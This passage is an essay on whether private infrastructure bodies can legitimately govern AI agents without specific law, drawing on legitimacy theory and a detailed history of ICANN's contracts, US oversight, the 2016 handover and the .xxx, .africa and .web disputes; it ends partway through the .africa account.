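# Can Private Infrastructure Bodies Legitimately Govern AI Agents Where No Law Does?

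## What private governance of AI agents means and how to judge its legitimacy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or calling other software, with little step-by-step direction. As people use agents for more tasks, the organisations that run shared parts of the internet have started to make rules for them. Some decide which agents may reach a website, while others give agents names and credentials or set out how they should behave. A private infrastructure body is a company, foundation or association that can set rules for others because it controls a shared technical resource. Legislatures have given these bodies very little guidance on what the rules should be, which leaves open whether the bodies have the right to make them or only the power to do so.

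Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel. When the agent tries to open the airline's website, the company the airline pays to host the site and screen out attacks may block the agent as an unwanted bot before it reaches the airline. The hotel may want to know whose agent is calling. The agent's developer may have obtained a domain name for it from a registry, and a certificate tying the agent to that name from a certificate authority (a company that checks who controls a name and signs a digital statement saying so). To search for rooms, the agent calls the hotel's booking software in a common format such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the people who maintain the format decide what a request can contain and how an agent shows that it has permission. The developer may also have publicly promised that its agents will never spend money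 without asking first. The traveller chose the agent, and perhaps the airline, but has probably never heard of the other bodies.

These rules govern access, identity and conduct. Access rules cover whether an agent may reach a website or service, and on what terms. Identity rules cover an agent's name, who is responsible for it, and how others can check. Conduct rules cover what an agent may do once it has access, and what its developer must prevent. A host that cannot tell agents apart can only block or admit them all, so access comes to depend on identity. Conduct rules, in turn, have little force unless someone can deny access to agents that break them. A body that starts by issuing names can therefore end up with influence over access and conduct as well.

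### How ICANN's contracts bind people

The Domain Name System (DNS) has the longest record of private rule-making of any shared internet resource. It turns names such as example.org into the numbers computers use to find one another. A lookup reads the name from right to left, starting with the root zone, a single list of all the top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .com or .org) and the servers that hold the records for each. To find example.org, a computer learns from the root where the .org servers are. Those servers direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the number. Computers store earlier answers, so they can usually skip most of these steps, but every answer traces back to the root.

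A registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain and keeps its master list of names. Registrars sell the names to the public. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) sits above both. It is a California nonprofit that has coordinated the system since 1998, for many years under US government supervision. ICANN has no statutory power and works through a chain of contracts, which covers generic domains such as .com and .org but not most country domains, such as .de.

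The top contract in the chain is ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), a standard contract whose current text the ICANN board approved on 12 March 2026. Under it, a company operates a top-level domain for a ten-year term that is normally renewed. In return, the company agrees to follow ICANN's existing policies and consents in advance to later ones, provided that ICANN follows its own procedure and keeps to a fixed range of topics. With narrow exceptions, the company may register names only through ICANN-accredited registrars, and it must give all of them access on equal terms.

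That last clause extends the rules to ordinary people. Under the registrar contract in ICANN's *Accredited Registrars*, a registrar must include certain terms in its agreement with every customer. The customer must provide accurate contact details and correct them within seven days of any change. If the customer doesn't answer the registrar's questions about those details for more than fifteen days, the registrar has grounds to suspend or cancel the domain name. The customer must also accept that the registrar may suspend, cancel or transfer the name under ICANN's policies, to correct a mistake or settle a dispute. A bakery in Lyon that buys a domain name therefore takes on obligations devised by ICANN, a nonprofit in California with which it has no contract.

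ICANN enforces the upper link by threatening to end the contract, under a fairly careful procedure. It must describe the breach in detail and give the registry thirty days to fix it. If the registry does not, ICANN may give at least thirty days' notice of termination, during which the registry can demand mediation. If mediation fails, the registry has twenty-one days to start arbitration, where ICANN must prove its case. If the contract ends, the registry has to hand over the data needed to run the domain, and ICANN decides "in its sole discretion" whether another operator should take over. (A company that keeps a domain purely for its own use has more protection.) In the same contract, ICANN promises the registry that it will operate openly and not single it out for different treatment without substantial and reasonable cause. The bakery, two contracts further down, has an agreement only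 with its registrar, although it can still go to court where either of them is based.

This matters mostly because a registry cannot easily leave. Formally, it can leave for any reason on 180 days' notice. It would keep its staff and machines but lose its entry in the root zone, which is the valuable part because almost every computer on the internet relies on that one list. Anybody may publish a rival list, and a few groups have, but a name on a rival list works only for people who have set their computers to use it. If the two lists send the same name to different places, users can no longer trust either. Each user therefore has a reason to stay with the list that everyone else uses. Whoever decides what goes into that list can attach conditions to an entry, and people will accept conditions that they would reject from a body they could do without.

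Defining a shared format gives a group a looser version of the same power. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare agent protocols with internet protocols and find that both spread through network effects, meaning that a new user gains more from joining as more people use the protocol. Nobody has to adopt it, yet the group that defines it holds considerable power "without any formalised authority". Official backing sometimes does little to overcome network effects. In the 1980s the European Community, the national telephone administrations and large manufacturers supported a rival set of networking standards called OSI, but it lost to TCP/IP, which universities and researchers were already using. Still, a format is less binding than a list, which can assign example.org to only one party, because a developer can depart from a published format, or add to it, and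 keep working with those who accept the change.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts that AI has any comparable point of control. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he called proposals for the global governance of AI laughable, partly because there is no central root zone from which to govern it. He was talking about AI as a whole. A widely used registry of agent names, or a company that screens traffic for a large share of the world's websites, would be a narrower point of control, but it could work in much the same way as a root zone.

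### What "absence of law" means

Many existing laws apply to the trip to Lisbon. Contract law decides whether the traveller has to pay for the ticket. In the United States, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" formed it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. Fraud law reaches a person who uses an agent to deceive. Computer misuse laws, such as the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalise unauthorised entry into computer systems. A dominant company that shuts out its competitors' agents may have to answer to a competition authority. ICANN's own contracts also depend on general law, because arbitrators and courts enforce them.

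Law made specifically for agents is mostly missing. Such a law might settle when a host may refuse an agent that acts for a paying customer, who may issue identities to agents and after what checks, or what an agent must do before it spends somebody's money. As of late 2026, the United States appears to have no general federal statute on any of these points. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it has so far supported a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and a request for comments on their security. This work is preparation for standards and places no obligations on private bodies. The European Union has gone further in regulating conduct. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to agents that meet its definition of an AI system, imposes heavier duties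 where the risk is higher, and requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI. It does not settle which agents a website should admit or set up a system for naming them.

"Absence of law" here means that general law applies but there is little law specific to AI agents. This tends to favour whoever writes the private rules. A court asked to enforce a contract will look at whether the parties agreed to it and whether it breaks a general prohibition, but it will not usually ask whether the body that wrote the terms was suited to govern everyone who ends up under them. A private rule can therefore be lawful even if the body that wrote it was unsuited to that role.

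### What would give a private body the right to make rules

That second question is about legitimacy, which has two meanings. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The normative sense matters here. If developers register their agents with a body because websites will otherwise refuse the agents, and also tell a survey that they are content, the body has power and acceptance, but neither establishes a right to rule. Serving people's interests doesn't establish one either, since, as Buchanan and Keohane point out, one can sensibly ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate. A right to rule gives people a moral reason to follow a rule, or at least not to obstruct it, even when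 they think the rule is a poor one. Members of a club who have agreed to its rules, for example, have such a reason.

Political scientists usually classify the sources of such a right by the stage of government at which they arise. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve their common problems. He adds that a good record on one does not fully compensate for failure on the other. His point that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake is also useful for technical bodies. A committee needs very little justification to set the date format for booking requests, but a great deal to keep one developer's agents out of most travel websites.

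Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, places throughput legitimacy between input and output legitimacy. She uses the term for the quality of an institution's decision-making process, meaning whether it is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to organised groups. Due process belongs at this stage. It gives a person harmed by a decision notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial decider and an effective appeal. Throughput is the easiest kind of legitimacy for private bodies to supply, because they can publish minutes and open comment periods without permission. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, regards it as indispensable but no substitute for the other two.

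Both authors were writing about the European Union, which has elected national governments behind it. A body that names AI agents has no such governments behind it, and it is unclear who its "people" would be, since developers, users, website owners and bystanders all have some claim and their interests conflict. Buchanan and Keohane come closer to this problem because they deal with institutions that have no electorate of their own, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. They argue that the consent of states does not make such an institution legitimate, because many states lack legitimacy themselves and so cannot pass it on. They also reject the demand that it be a global democracy, because no global public exists to run one.

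Buchanan and Keohane instead propose several tests, and an institution has a stronger claim the more of them it meets. It must not persist in serious injustice. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and its claim weakens if a clearly better alternative is available without excessive disruption. It must show integrity, meaning that its performance roughly matches its declared goals and procedures. It must also be accountable, which requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and somebody able to penalize it when it does not. It also matters to whom the institution is accountable. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank was highly accountable for years, but chiefly to its largest donors. They therefore want outsiders to have enough information to dispute the terms of accountability, and they treat a persistent refusal to supply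 it as grounds for presuming an institution illegitimate.

These tests are difficult to apply to private bodies for two reasons. First, Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and the institutions they discuss all rest on agreements between governments. A private body with no public mandate would therefore be presumed illegitimate. Second, contracts with the people under its rules don't fully answer this objection, though its defenders can argue that a contract is a more direct kind of consent than a treaty. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent can confer legitimacy when a small country joins the WTO because staying out would hurt it too much. A developer who must accept a registry's terms or do without customers is in much the same position.

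The other problem is entrenchment, which occurs when a body becomes too hard to contest, replace or leave. The comparative test counts an alternative only if people can reach it with reasonable effort. A body that makes leaving harder can therefore pass the test more easily, although nobody is better off, so ease of exit has to be judged separately.

The last distinction is between consulting people and giving them a formal share in the decision. ICANN describes its approach as multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make rules together and no group is formally in charge. In the Internet Governance Project keynote, Mueller complained that any organisation can claim this label by inviting enough people, and that the real question is "who decides?" He was not attacking ICANN, whose independence from governments he defends. Schmidt similarly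 classes consultation with the people as throughput and participation by them as input. Someone who submits a comment has been heard but has not authorised the result, and may have opposed it.

### Five questions

These theories reduce to five questions that can be put to ICANN and to the newer bodies alike.

1. Who authorised the body to make rules? The answer might be a legislature, a government contract, the people under the rules, or nobody. A founder's decision to set up a foundation shows where the body came from, which is a different matter.

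2. Who can take part, and does taking part include a vote or only a chance to comment? Open meetings count for less if only large companies can afford to send people to them year after year.

3. What notice and appeal does an affected person get? The person most affected is often not a party to the contract. A registry facing termination can insist on an arbitration in which ICANN has to prove its case, while a traveller whose agent is turned away may never learn which company refused it, or why.

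4. Who can overrule the body? Independent central banks and regulators also make binding choices without standing for election, but as Scharpf notes, they generally owe their independence to legislation that states their purpose, and an ordinary law could reverse their decisions or end that independence. A private body may answer to a court, an arbitrator, its own members or a competition authority, each with a narrower power than a parliament's. States can also act on their own territory, and ICANN disclaims liability in its registry contract if a government blocks a top-level domain there.

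5. How easily can people leave the body or replace it? Those who can leave are not always those who bear the rules. An airline that dislikes how its host treats agents can move its website to another host. The developer whose agents the host turned away is not the host's customer and has nothing to cancel.

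## How the United States government created, supervised and released ICANN

ICANN coordinated the domain name system under agreements with the US government for its first eighteen years, and has done so without them since October 2016. Its history is the closest there is to a test of whether a private body can govern a shared resource with no state behind it. The test is imperfect because the government chose ICANN from several candidates, held a veto over changes to the root zone for most of those years, and ended its oversight only after ICANN had accepted new checks on its board.

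### The White Paper and the first board

Before ICANN, the internet's central records depended largely on one computer scientist and one company. Jon Postel, at the University of Southern California, kept the lists of names and numbers under contracts with the Defense Department, work that became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The company, Network Solutions, registered names in .com, .org and .net and kept the master copy of the root zone under an agreement with another federal agency. By the mid-1990s, businesses were fighting over names, complaining about Network Solutions' monopoly, and asking who had the authority to add top-level domains. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller says the engineers in charge were extremely competent but had ended up making policy about markets and trademarks.

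In 1997 President Clinton directed the Department of Commerce to privatise the system. The Department first proposed binding rules but, after receiving more than 650 comments, issued a statement of policy instead. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Department, wrote the statement, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper. In it the government offered to sign an agreement with a new nonprofit corporation that private parties would set up. The corporation was to follow four principles: keep the internet stable, use competition where possible, coordinate privately and from the bottom up, and represent users around the world.

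The White Paper had no legal force, but it described fairly fully what would make such a corporation legitimate. The board should "derive legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders", and governments could advise it but not hold seats on it. NTIA suggested supermajority votes to protect against capture by a self-interested faction. Anyone directly affected should be able to state a position, have the corporation consider it, and appeal. NTIA also refused to exempt the corporation from antitrust law, reasoning that the threat of lawsuits would help keep it accountable. NTIA wanted to finish the handover by 30 September 2000 at the latest.

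Five groups sent in proposals, and Postel submitted ICANN's. *Department of Commerce* (2000), a legal review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that he chose the interim board by asking the internet community for suggestions, then picking people of good reputation who had stayed out of the earlier disputes. Commerce officials told GAO that they took no part. Some people in the internet community called the process mysterious, and one expert GAO interviewed believed that the government had settled on Postel's group in advance. Postel died in October 1998, before the Department had finished its review. The Department signed an agreement with ICANN on 25 November, after a ten-day comment period. ICANN therefore began with directors chosen by one man and recognition from one government's executive branch. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and the people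 who would come under ICANN's rules had not voted.

### What the government could do to ICANN

Several agreements ran side by side, and each gave the government a different kind of power.

| Agreement | Years | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of Understanding | 1998–2006 | Set tasks for ICANN to complete before a handover, and extend the agreement if it had not |
| Joint Project Agreement | 2006–2009 | Keep reviewing ICANN's progress and decide whether it was ready |
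| Affirmation of Commitments | From 2009 | Join periodic reviews of ICANN alongside other parties, or withdraw |
| IANA functions contract | 2000–2016 | Approve or refuse each change to the root zone, or give the work to another body |
| Agreement with Network Solutions, later Verisign | From 1998 | Direct the company that maintained the master copy of the root zone |

The contract for the IANA functions was the strongest of these, because it covered changes to the root zone. Yet NTIA never refused a change that ICANN sent it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016). The report describes NTIA's daily role as clerical and its larger role as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job or fell under the control of one group.

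The government had other ways to influence ICANN. In 1999, when ICANN was little more than six months old, the Department recommended that it hold its board meetings in public and suspend its fee on each domain name until it had an elected board, as the journalist Nick Patience reported. ICANN agreed to both. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled a competition for the next IANA contract because no bid met its requirements. ICANN, which had held the contract since 2000, had to bid again and won it in July.

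The handover planned for 2000 was repeatedly delayed. In 2002, GAO's *Internet Management* found that progress was limited and the outcome uncertain. Mueller argues that the government felt unable to leave because few people trusted ICANN in its early years. The government's continued presence undermined ICANN's claim to be independent. The Affirmation of Commitments loosened the arrangement in 2009 by assigning reviews of ICANN to panels on which the US government was one of several participants, although NTIA kept its veto over the root zone.

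### Was the arrangement lawful?

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, thought it was not. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, Froomkin (2000) started from the claim that ICANN was making policy, even though it described its work as technical coordination. Deciding how many top-level domains should exist, for example, determines who may compete with whom. ICANN could enforce such decisions because the Department of Commerce controlled the root zone and let ICANN use that control.

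Froomkin argued that the government was breaking the law whether ICANN was acting for the Department or for itself. If ICANN was acting for the Department, its rules were in effect federal rules, so the Administrative Procedure Act entitled the public to notice of them, a chance to comment and a right to challenge them in court. If ICANN was acting for itself, the government had handed public power to a private group, which the Constitution restricts under the nondelegation doctrine. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Froomkin proposed dividing responsibility for domain names among a transnational group of "policy partners" that would work with the Department.

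GAO had already given the government's side some support in its July 2000 review. It found that the rules on notice and comment did not apply to the White Paper, which was a general statement of policy because it bound nobody and left important matters to private parties. A separate law forbids agencies to set up corporations to act for them unless Congress has authorised it, and GAO found no breach because Postel and others had created ICANN. GAO had earlier found, however, that the Federal Communications Commission broke the same law by directing the creation of two corporations.

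This answers only part of Froomkin's case. GAO looked mainly at how ICANN was created, and none of its questions concerned the nondelegation doctrine, whereas Froomkin objected mostly to what ICANN later did with the Department's backing. Joe Sims, ICANN's outside lawyer, and Cynthia Bauerly published a fuller defence. They could point out that no statute had put the Department in charge of domain names, which makes it hard to say what public power it had delegated. Froomkin (2002), in *Form and Substance in Cyberspace*, replied that the government continued to assert control in practice. He also wanted ICANN to stop making policy and confine itself to technical standards and coordination.

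No court appears to have settled the dispute, and the end of the contract in 2016 removed most of its legal basis. The underlying complaint was that people had no democratic control over the rules. The government's departure left that problem in place and ended ICANN's only link, a weak one, to an elected government.

### The election of 2000

The Department had made its approval conditional on ICANN having a membership with some role in electing the board. According to Mueller, the Internet Society and ICANN's other backers hated the idea. ICANN's lawyers saw their job as protecting the corporation from outside disruption, which he calls "not entirely unreasonable" but says they took to an extreme. ICANN delayed the vote and cut the number of seats up for election from nine to five, one for each region. In October 2000, about 34,000 people voted online. Two of the winners were well-known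 critics of ICANN: Karl Auerbach, an American engineer, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

Mueller says that the rest of the board isolated these directors and kept them out of its decisions. ICANN then abolished the elections in its 2002 reforms and had a nominating committee choose many of the directors. Its president, Stuart Lynn, considered worldwide online elections unworkable. He had a point, since 34,000 volunteers were a tiny fraction of the internet's users and no register of eligible voters existed. But ICANN offered working groups, comment periods and advisory committees instead of trying to improve the vote. In Schmidt's terms, it replaced a share in the decision with consultation. The board could end the elections on its own authority because ICANN's members had no legal right to the vote.

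### .xxx and informal pressure

The dispute over .xxx gives a better idea of American influence than the fact that NTIA never used its veto. In 2004 the company ICM Registry applied to run .xxx as a domain for pornography. On 1 June 2005 ICANN's board told its staff to negotiate a contract, which ICM took as approval. In August the head of NTIA, Michael Gallagher, wrote to ICANN that the Department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails expressing concern, and asked it to allow more time. The chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise ICANN's board, made a similar request. The board postponed its decision, voted down a draft contract in May 2006, and rejected the application in March 2007.

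ICM then used ICANN's Independent Review Process (IRP), an arbitration in which panellists decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. In February 2010 two of the three panellists found that the board had decided in June 2005 that ICM met the criteria. They concluded that reopening the question afterwards was not consistent with neutral, objective and fair application of ICANN's documented policy. The panel held that its findings were only advisory (the process became binding later), but ICANN accepted them and approved .xxx in March 2011. The GAC had just told the board that the domain had no active support among governments and that some emphatically opposed it. NTIA publicly regretted the decision but let .xxx into the root zone.

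No one can know what the board would have done without the letters, because much of the pornography industry also opposed .xxx and several directors doubted that ICM had the support of the businesses it meant to serve. But the timing suggests that a letter from the government that controlled the root zone carried unusual weight. A board that needs that government's approval has good reason to heed its objections early, so the government may never have to refuse anything. The pressure delayed .xxx by almost six years but did not stop it. An advisory ruling with published reasons helped ICANN reverse its position, against the wishes of most of the governments that had commented.

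### The handover, 2014–2016

By 2012 the contract had become a diplomatic problem. The United States was telling other governments to keep out of running the internet while keeping a special role for itself. According to Mueller, those governments pressed this contradiction hard that December at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had no direct connection with ICANN, but they made the US role harder to defend. That October the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical infrastructure called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions.

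On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its supervisory role, and asked ICANN to coordinate a plan for this. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

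One set of working groups decided who should take over NTIA's role. The group on domain names, with 19 members and 115 other participants, found this especially hard and missed its January 2015 deadline. Some wanted a separate organisation to supervise ICANN's handling of the root zone, while others preferred to leave the task to ICANN under tighter controls. Under the compromise, a new ICANN subsidiary does the technical work under a contract with ICANN, and a committee of customers monitors its performance. This left ICANN supervising its own subsidiary, which made it important who would supervise ICANN.

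A second working group dealt with ICANN's accountability. Anyone could join its discussions, but only members appointed by ICANN's constituent groups took part in decisions. They checked their proposals against 37 possible failures, including insolvency and capture by a single group. NTIA refused to complete the handover until both halves of the plan were ready, a decision Mueller praises. The refusal also affects what the case can prove, because ICANN had put off accountability for more than a decade and accepted extensive reform when a government could withhold something it badly wanted.

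In a 2020 book, Nicola Palladino and Mauro Santaniello of the University of Salerno assessed the input, throughput and output legitimacy of the process, asking among other things whether it included everyone with a stake and how it distributed the seats. Oppermann reports in *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, a review of the book, that business held a dominant share of the voting positions. Palladino and Santaniello found that technical and economic interests dominated the drafting, that governments had a significant presence, and that civil society was "a very marginal voice". They call the handover a missed opportunity to repair ICANN's legitimacy and conclude that it strengthened already powerful companies and Western organisations.

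Counting seats can show who had the power to decide, but not whether a different group would have written a different plan. Oppermann largely accepts the findings but criticises the book's own Western outlook. Mueller thinks far better of the outcome, but agrees that the imbalance arises because taking part requires time and money, so specialists and companies with a commercial interest tend to stay longest.

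Opponents in the US Congress feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN once the United States had left. Supporters replied that the American role gave other governments their best argument for taking control. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress 30 legislative days to examine the plan, but the bill did not become law. Congress did use the budget to bar NTIA from spending money in fiscal years 2015 and 2016 on giving up its role. The second ban ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 2016, the day the contract was due to expire, and attempts to extend the ban failed. Senator Ted Cruz's bill to forbid the handover without a new statute also failed.

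Two days before the deadline, Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the transfer was unconstitutional. Judge George Hanks refused to block the transfer. In his order, quoted in Murphy's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016), he found that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable injury. The contract expired that night. The states dropped the case two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016), so the court never ruled on the merits.

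### The powers that replaced the contract

The reformers gave the government's role as backstop to a new legal entity, the Empowered Community. Its five members are groups within ICANN that represent the regional registries of internet addresses, the managers of country domains, those with an interest in generic domains, individual users, and governments. The Empowered Community formally appoints ICANN's directors. As an unincorporated association under California law, it has a legal identity separate from the board and can go to court to enforce its rights.

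Its powers look considerable on paper. It can reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, remove one director or the whole board, and start a binding IRP case at ICANN's expense. Changes to the "fundamental" bylaws need its approval and that of three-quarters of the board. To use most of these powers, a member must petition and win other members' support within a few weeks. A formal request that the board reconsider a decision, for instance, needs three members in favour and no more than one against.

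The community has used its power of approval for routine matters, such as a change in which board committee handles complaints. It has almost never used its power to object, and it appears never to have rejected a budget or removed a director. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023) records a typical result: the period for objecting to several bylaw changes ended without a petition. When the address registries used their right of inspection to seek documents about the proposed sale of .org's registry, ICANN refused, as Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* reports.

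The first attempt at a joint objection came in June 2025, after the board indefinitely postponed the next review of ICANN's accountability and transparency. The bylaws require this review every five years, an obligation that dates back to the Affirmation of Commitments. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual users, asked the other four members to help it challenge the postponement. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, reports that none supported it. The country-domain managers opposed the challenge outright, arguing that constant reviews had become a "vicious cycle" and that ICANN should first decide which ones it needed.

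The board then approved a bylaw amendment to govern the continued suspension of this review and two others. The users' committee objected in At-Large Advisory Committee's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the board was changing its obligations after missing them. It calculated that the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029, nine years after the last. Again no other body supported the committee, and its petition lapsed on 9 June 2026, according to Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026).

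An unused power may still influence a board, as NTIA's veto probably did, because a board that expects trouble will compromise beforehand. The other members may also have agreed with the board. Their complaint about reviews was reasonable, since volunteers do much of the work and ICANN had not yet carried out all the recommendations of earlier reviews. But the two failed petitions suggest a weakness in the design. NTIA was outside ICANN and could act alone, whereas the Empowered Community can act only if several groups with different interests agree, and all of them have to keep working with the board afterwards. Money is also an obstacle for the smaller groups. According to Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute*, ICANN's intellectual property constituency looked for partners to challenge the board and found that no other group could afford to join.

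### What states can still do

ICANN has kept the root zone working for ten years without a government contract, so private coordination of this kind can evidently continue after the government withdraws. But ICANN is still subject to law. It remains a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation, a status the handover plan kept by design. California's Attorney General supervises such corporations and used that authority during the dispute over .org. Courts can hear claims against ICANN, including antitrust claims, and the Empowered Community depends on California law for its right to appoint and remove directors.

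American sanctions also apply to ICANN. It may need a licence from the US Treasury before contracting with a registry or registrar in a country under broad sanctions, so US foreign policy can affect who takes part in a system meant for everyone. In 1998, some commenters objected that a headquarters in the United States would impose American law on the internet. NTIA answered that the corporation had to be based somewhere and that any other location would raise similar objections.

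Other governments rely mainly on the GAC and on their power over their own territory. The handover strengthened the GAC in one way and weakened it in others. ICANN's board now needs a 60 per cent vote to reject the committee's formal advice, up from a simple majority. However, this protection applies only if no government on the committee formally objects to the advice, so a single country can remove it. The GAC also has no vote when the Empowered Community considers whether to challenge a board decision based on the GAC's advice. The US government sits on the committee with the rest, but it alone has national jurisdiction over ICANN as a corporation. Congress has never passed a statute on domain names, but it still could, and ICANN would have to obey it.

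## What happens when someone challenges ICANN: the .africa and .web disputes

The Empowered Community acts for groups within ICANN. A single company or person with a complaint can instead ask the board to reconsider, go to the ombuds, or use the IRP, the arbitration that ICM used in its dispute over .xxx. ICANN (2021) lists these three as its main accountability mechanisms. The disputes over .africa and .web each lasted about a decade. In both, a company proved that ICANN had broken its own bylaws and still did not get the domain.

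### Three ways to complain

Reconsideration is the cheapest formal way to challenge ICANN. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, anyone materially affected by an action or inaction of the board or staff can ask the board to reconsider it. They must show that ICANN contradicted its own policies or commitments, overlooked important information, or relied on false information. They normally have 30 days to file and 25 pages for their argument, and ICANN pays the ordinary costs. The ombuds gives an opinion on most requests within 15 days. A committee of the board then makes a recommendation, and the full board must decide within 135 days of receiving the request. The committee works from the written record and can refuse a hearing. The weakness of this process is that the board makes the final decision on complaints about itself.

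The ombuds also takes complaints directly and handles them informally, through advice and mediation, but cannot overturn a decision. The ICANN Ombuds Office's *FY 2025 Year in Review* counts 36 cases within the office's remit, up by half from the year before. The most common subjects were relations within groups (28 per cent), unfair process (25 per cent) and incivility (22 per cent). The ombuds's help is much more useful to a volunteer shouted down by colleagues in a working group than to a company that has lost a top-level domain.

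Only the IRP lets outsiders decide. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), an established arbitration provider, administers it. ICANN and the claimant each choose one panellist, and those two choose a third. The panel examines the facts afresh and decides whether ICANN violated its articles of incorporation or bylaws. But when a claim arises from the board's fiduciary duties (the care and loyalty directors owe their corporation), the panel must let the board's decision stand if it falls "within the realm of reasonable business judgment".

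A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that it halt a decision. A claimant can also seek interim relief while the case continues. ICANN accepts these rulings as binding and agrees that courts may enforce them, but the panel's powers listed in the bylaws do not include awarding a domain to the claimant, cancelling a rival's contract or ordering damages. ICANN can therefore still decide the practical outcome after a panel has found it at fault.

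The bylaws set a target of six months for a decision, but according to *.web fight back in "court"* (Murphy, 2023), a case typically takes years and costs many hundreds of thousands of dollars in panel fees, excluding lawyers' fees. ICANN pays to maintain the system, but claimants ordinarily pay their own lawyers. ICANN encourages claimants to negotiate before filing, in what it calls a cooperative engagement process. A claimant who does not negotiate in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's reasonable legal costs, a risk ICANN does not face. ICANN has promised to look for ways to help nonprofits and others who could not otherwise afford a case.

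For years the system also lacked the standing panel that the bylaws require, a group of at least seven trained arbitrators from which the parties choose the three who hear their case. ICANN (2024) announced the first twelve members that September, after 99 people expressed interest and seven community members recommended a slate to the board. ICDR's *IRP Standing Panel* confirms that the panel is in place. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*, notes that ICANN had first promised the panel more than a decade earlier, and that one member was African while the rest were North American or European. Members serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for corruption or similar misconduct, which gives them some independence from the body that pays them. The delay also deprived claimants of an appeal, because the bylaws send appeals to the full standing panel.

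### The promise not to sue

Applicants for top-level domains depend heavily on the IRP because they give up the right to go to court. The Applicant Guidebook, ICANN's rulebook for its 2012 application round, required every applicant to promise not to sue over ICANN's handling of its application and to use ICANN's internal routes instead. ICANN received 1,930 applications on these terms.

Some applicants have argued that the waiver is void because California law does not let a party contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. Two federal judges in Los Angeles took different views in 2016. In April, one temporarily stopped ICANN from handing over .africa after finding serious questions about whether the waiver was enforceable. In November, according to a later ICANN filing, another relied on the waiver to dismiss a suit over .web by Ruby Glen, one of the applicants.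 The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal, reasoning that Ruby Glen still had a remedy because it could take ICANN to an IRP.

On that reasoning, the waiver is only as fair as the IRP. A court that found a breach of contract could award damages or, in some cases, order the losing side to carry out the contract. An applicant who signs the waiver gives up those remedies for a declaration and a recommendation from the IRP.

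### .africa

Two organisations applied for .africa in 2012. DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA), founded by Sophia Bekele, had campaigned for the domain for years. Its rival, the South African registry ZACR, had the support of the African Union Commission. ICANN's rules treated .africa as a geographic name, so an applicant needed the backing of at least 60 per cent of the continent's governments. In April 2013 the GAC, ICANN's committee of governments, advised the board that DCA's application should not proceed. A board committee accepted the advice in June and stopped evaluating the application.

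DCA began an IRP that October. While the case was pending, ICANN signed a contract with ZACR, and the panel told ICANN to delay adding .africa to the root zone. At the time, the bylaws limited hearings to legal argument and required all evidence in writing. Domain Mondo's *IRP Panel in DCA Trust Case Overrules ICANN Bylaws Provision* (2015) reports that the panel overruled that provision in April 2015, finding that it "unduly and improperly restricts" the panel's work. The panel then heard witnesses in person. The current bylaws omit the restriction and leave hearings to the rules of procedure.

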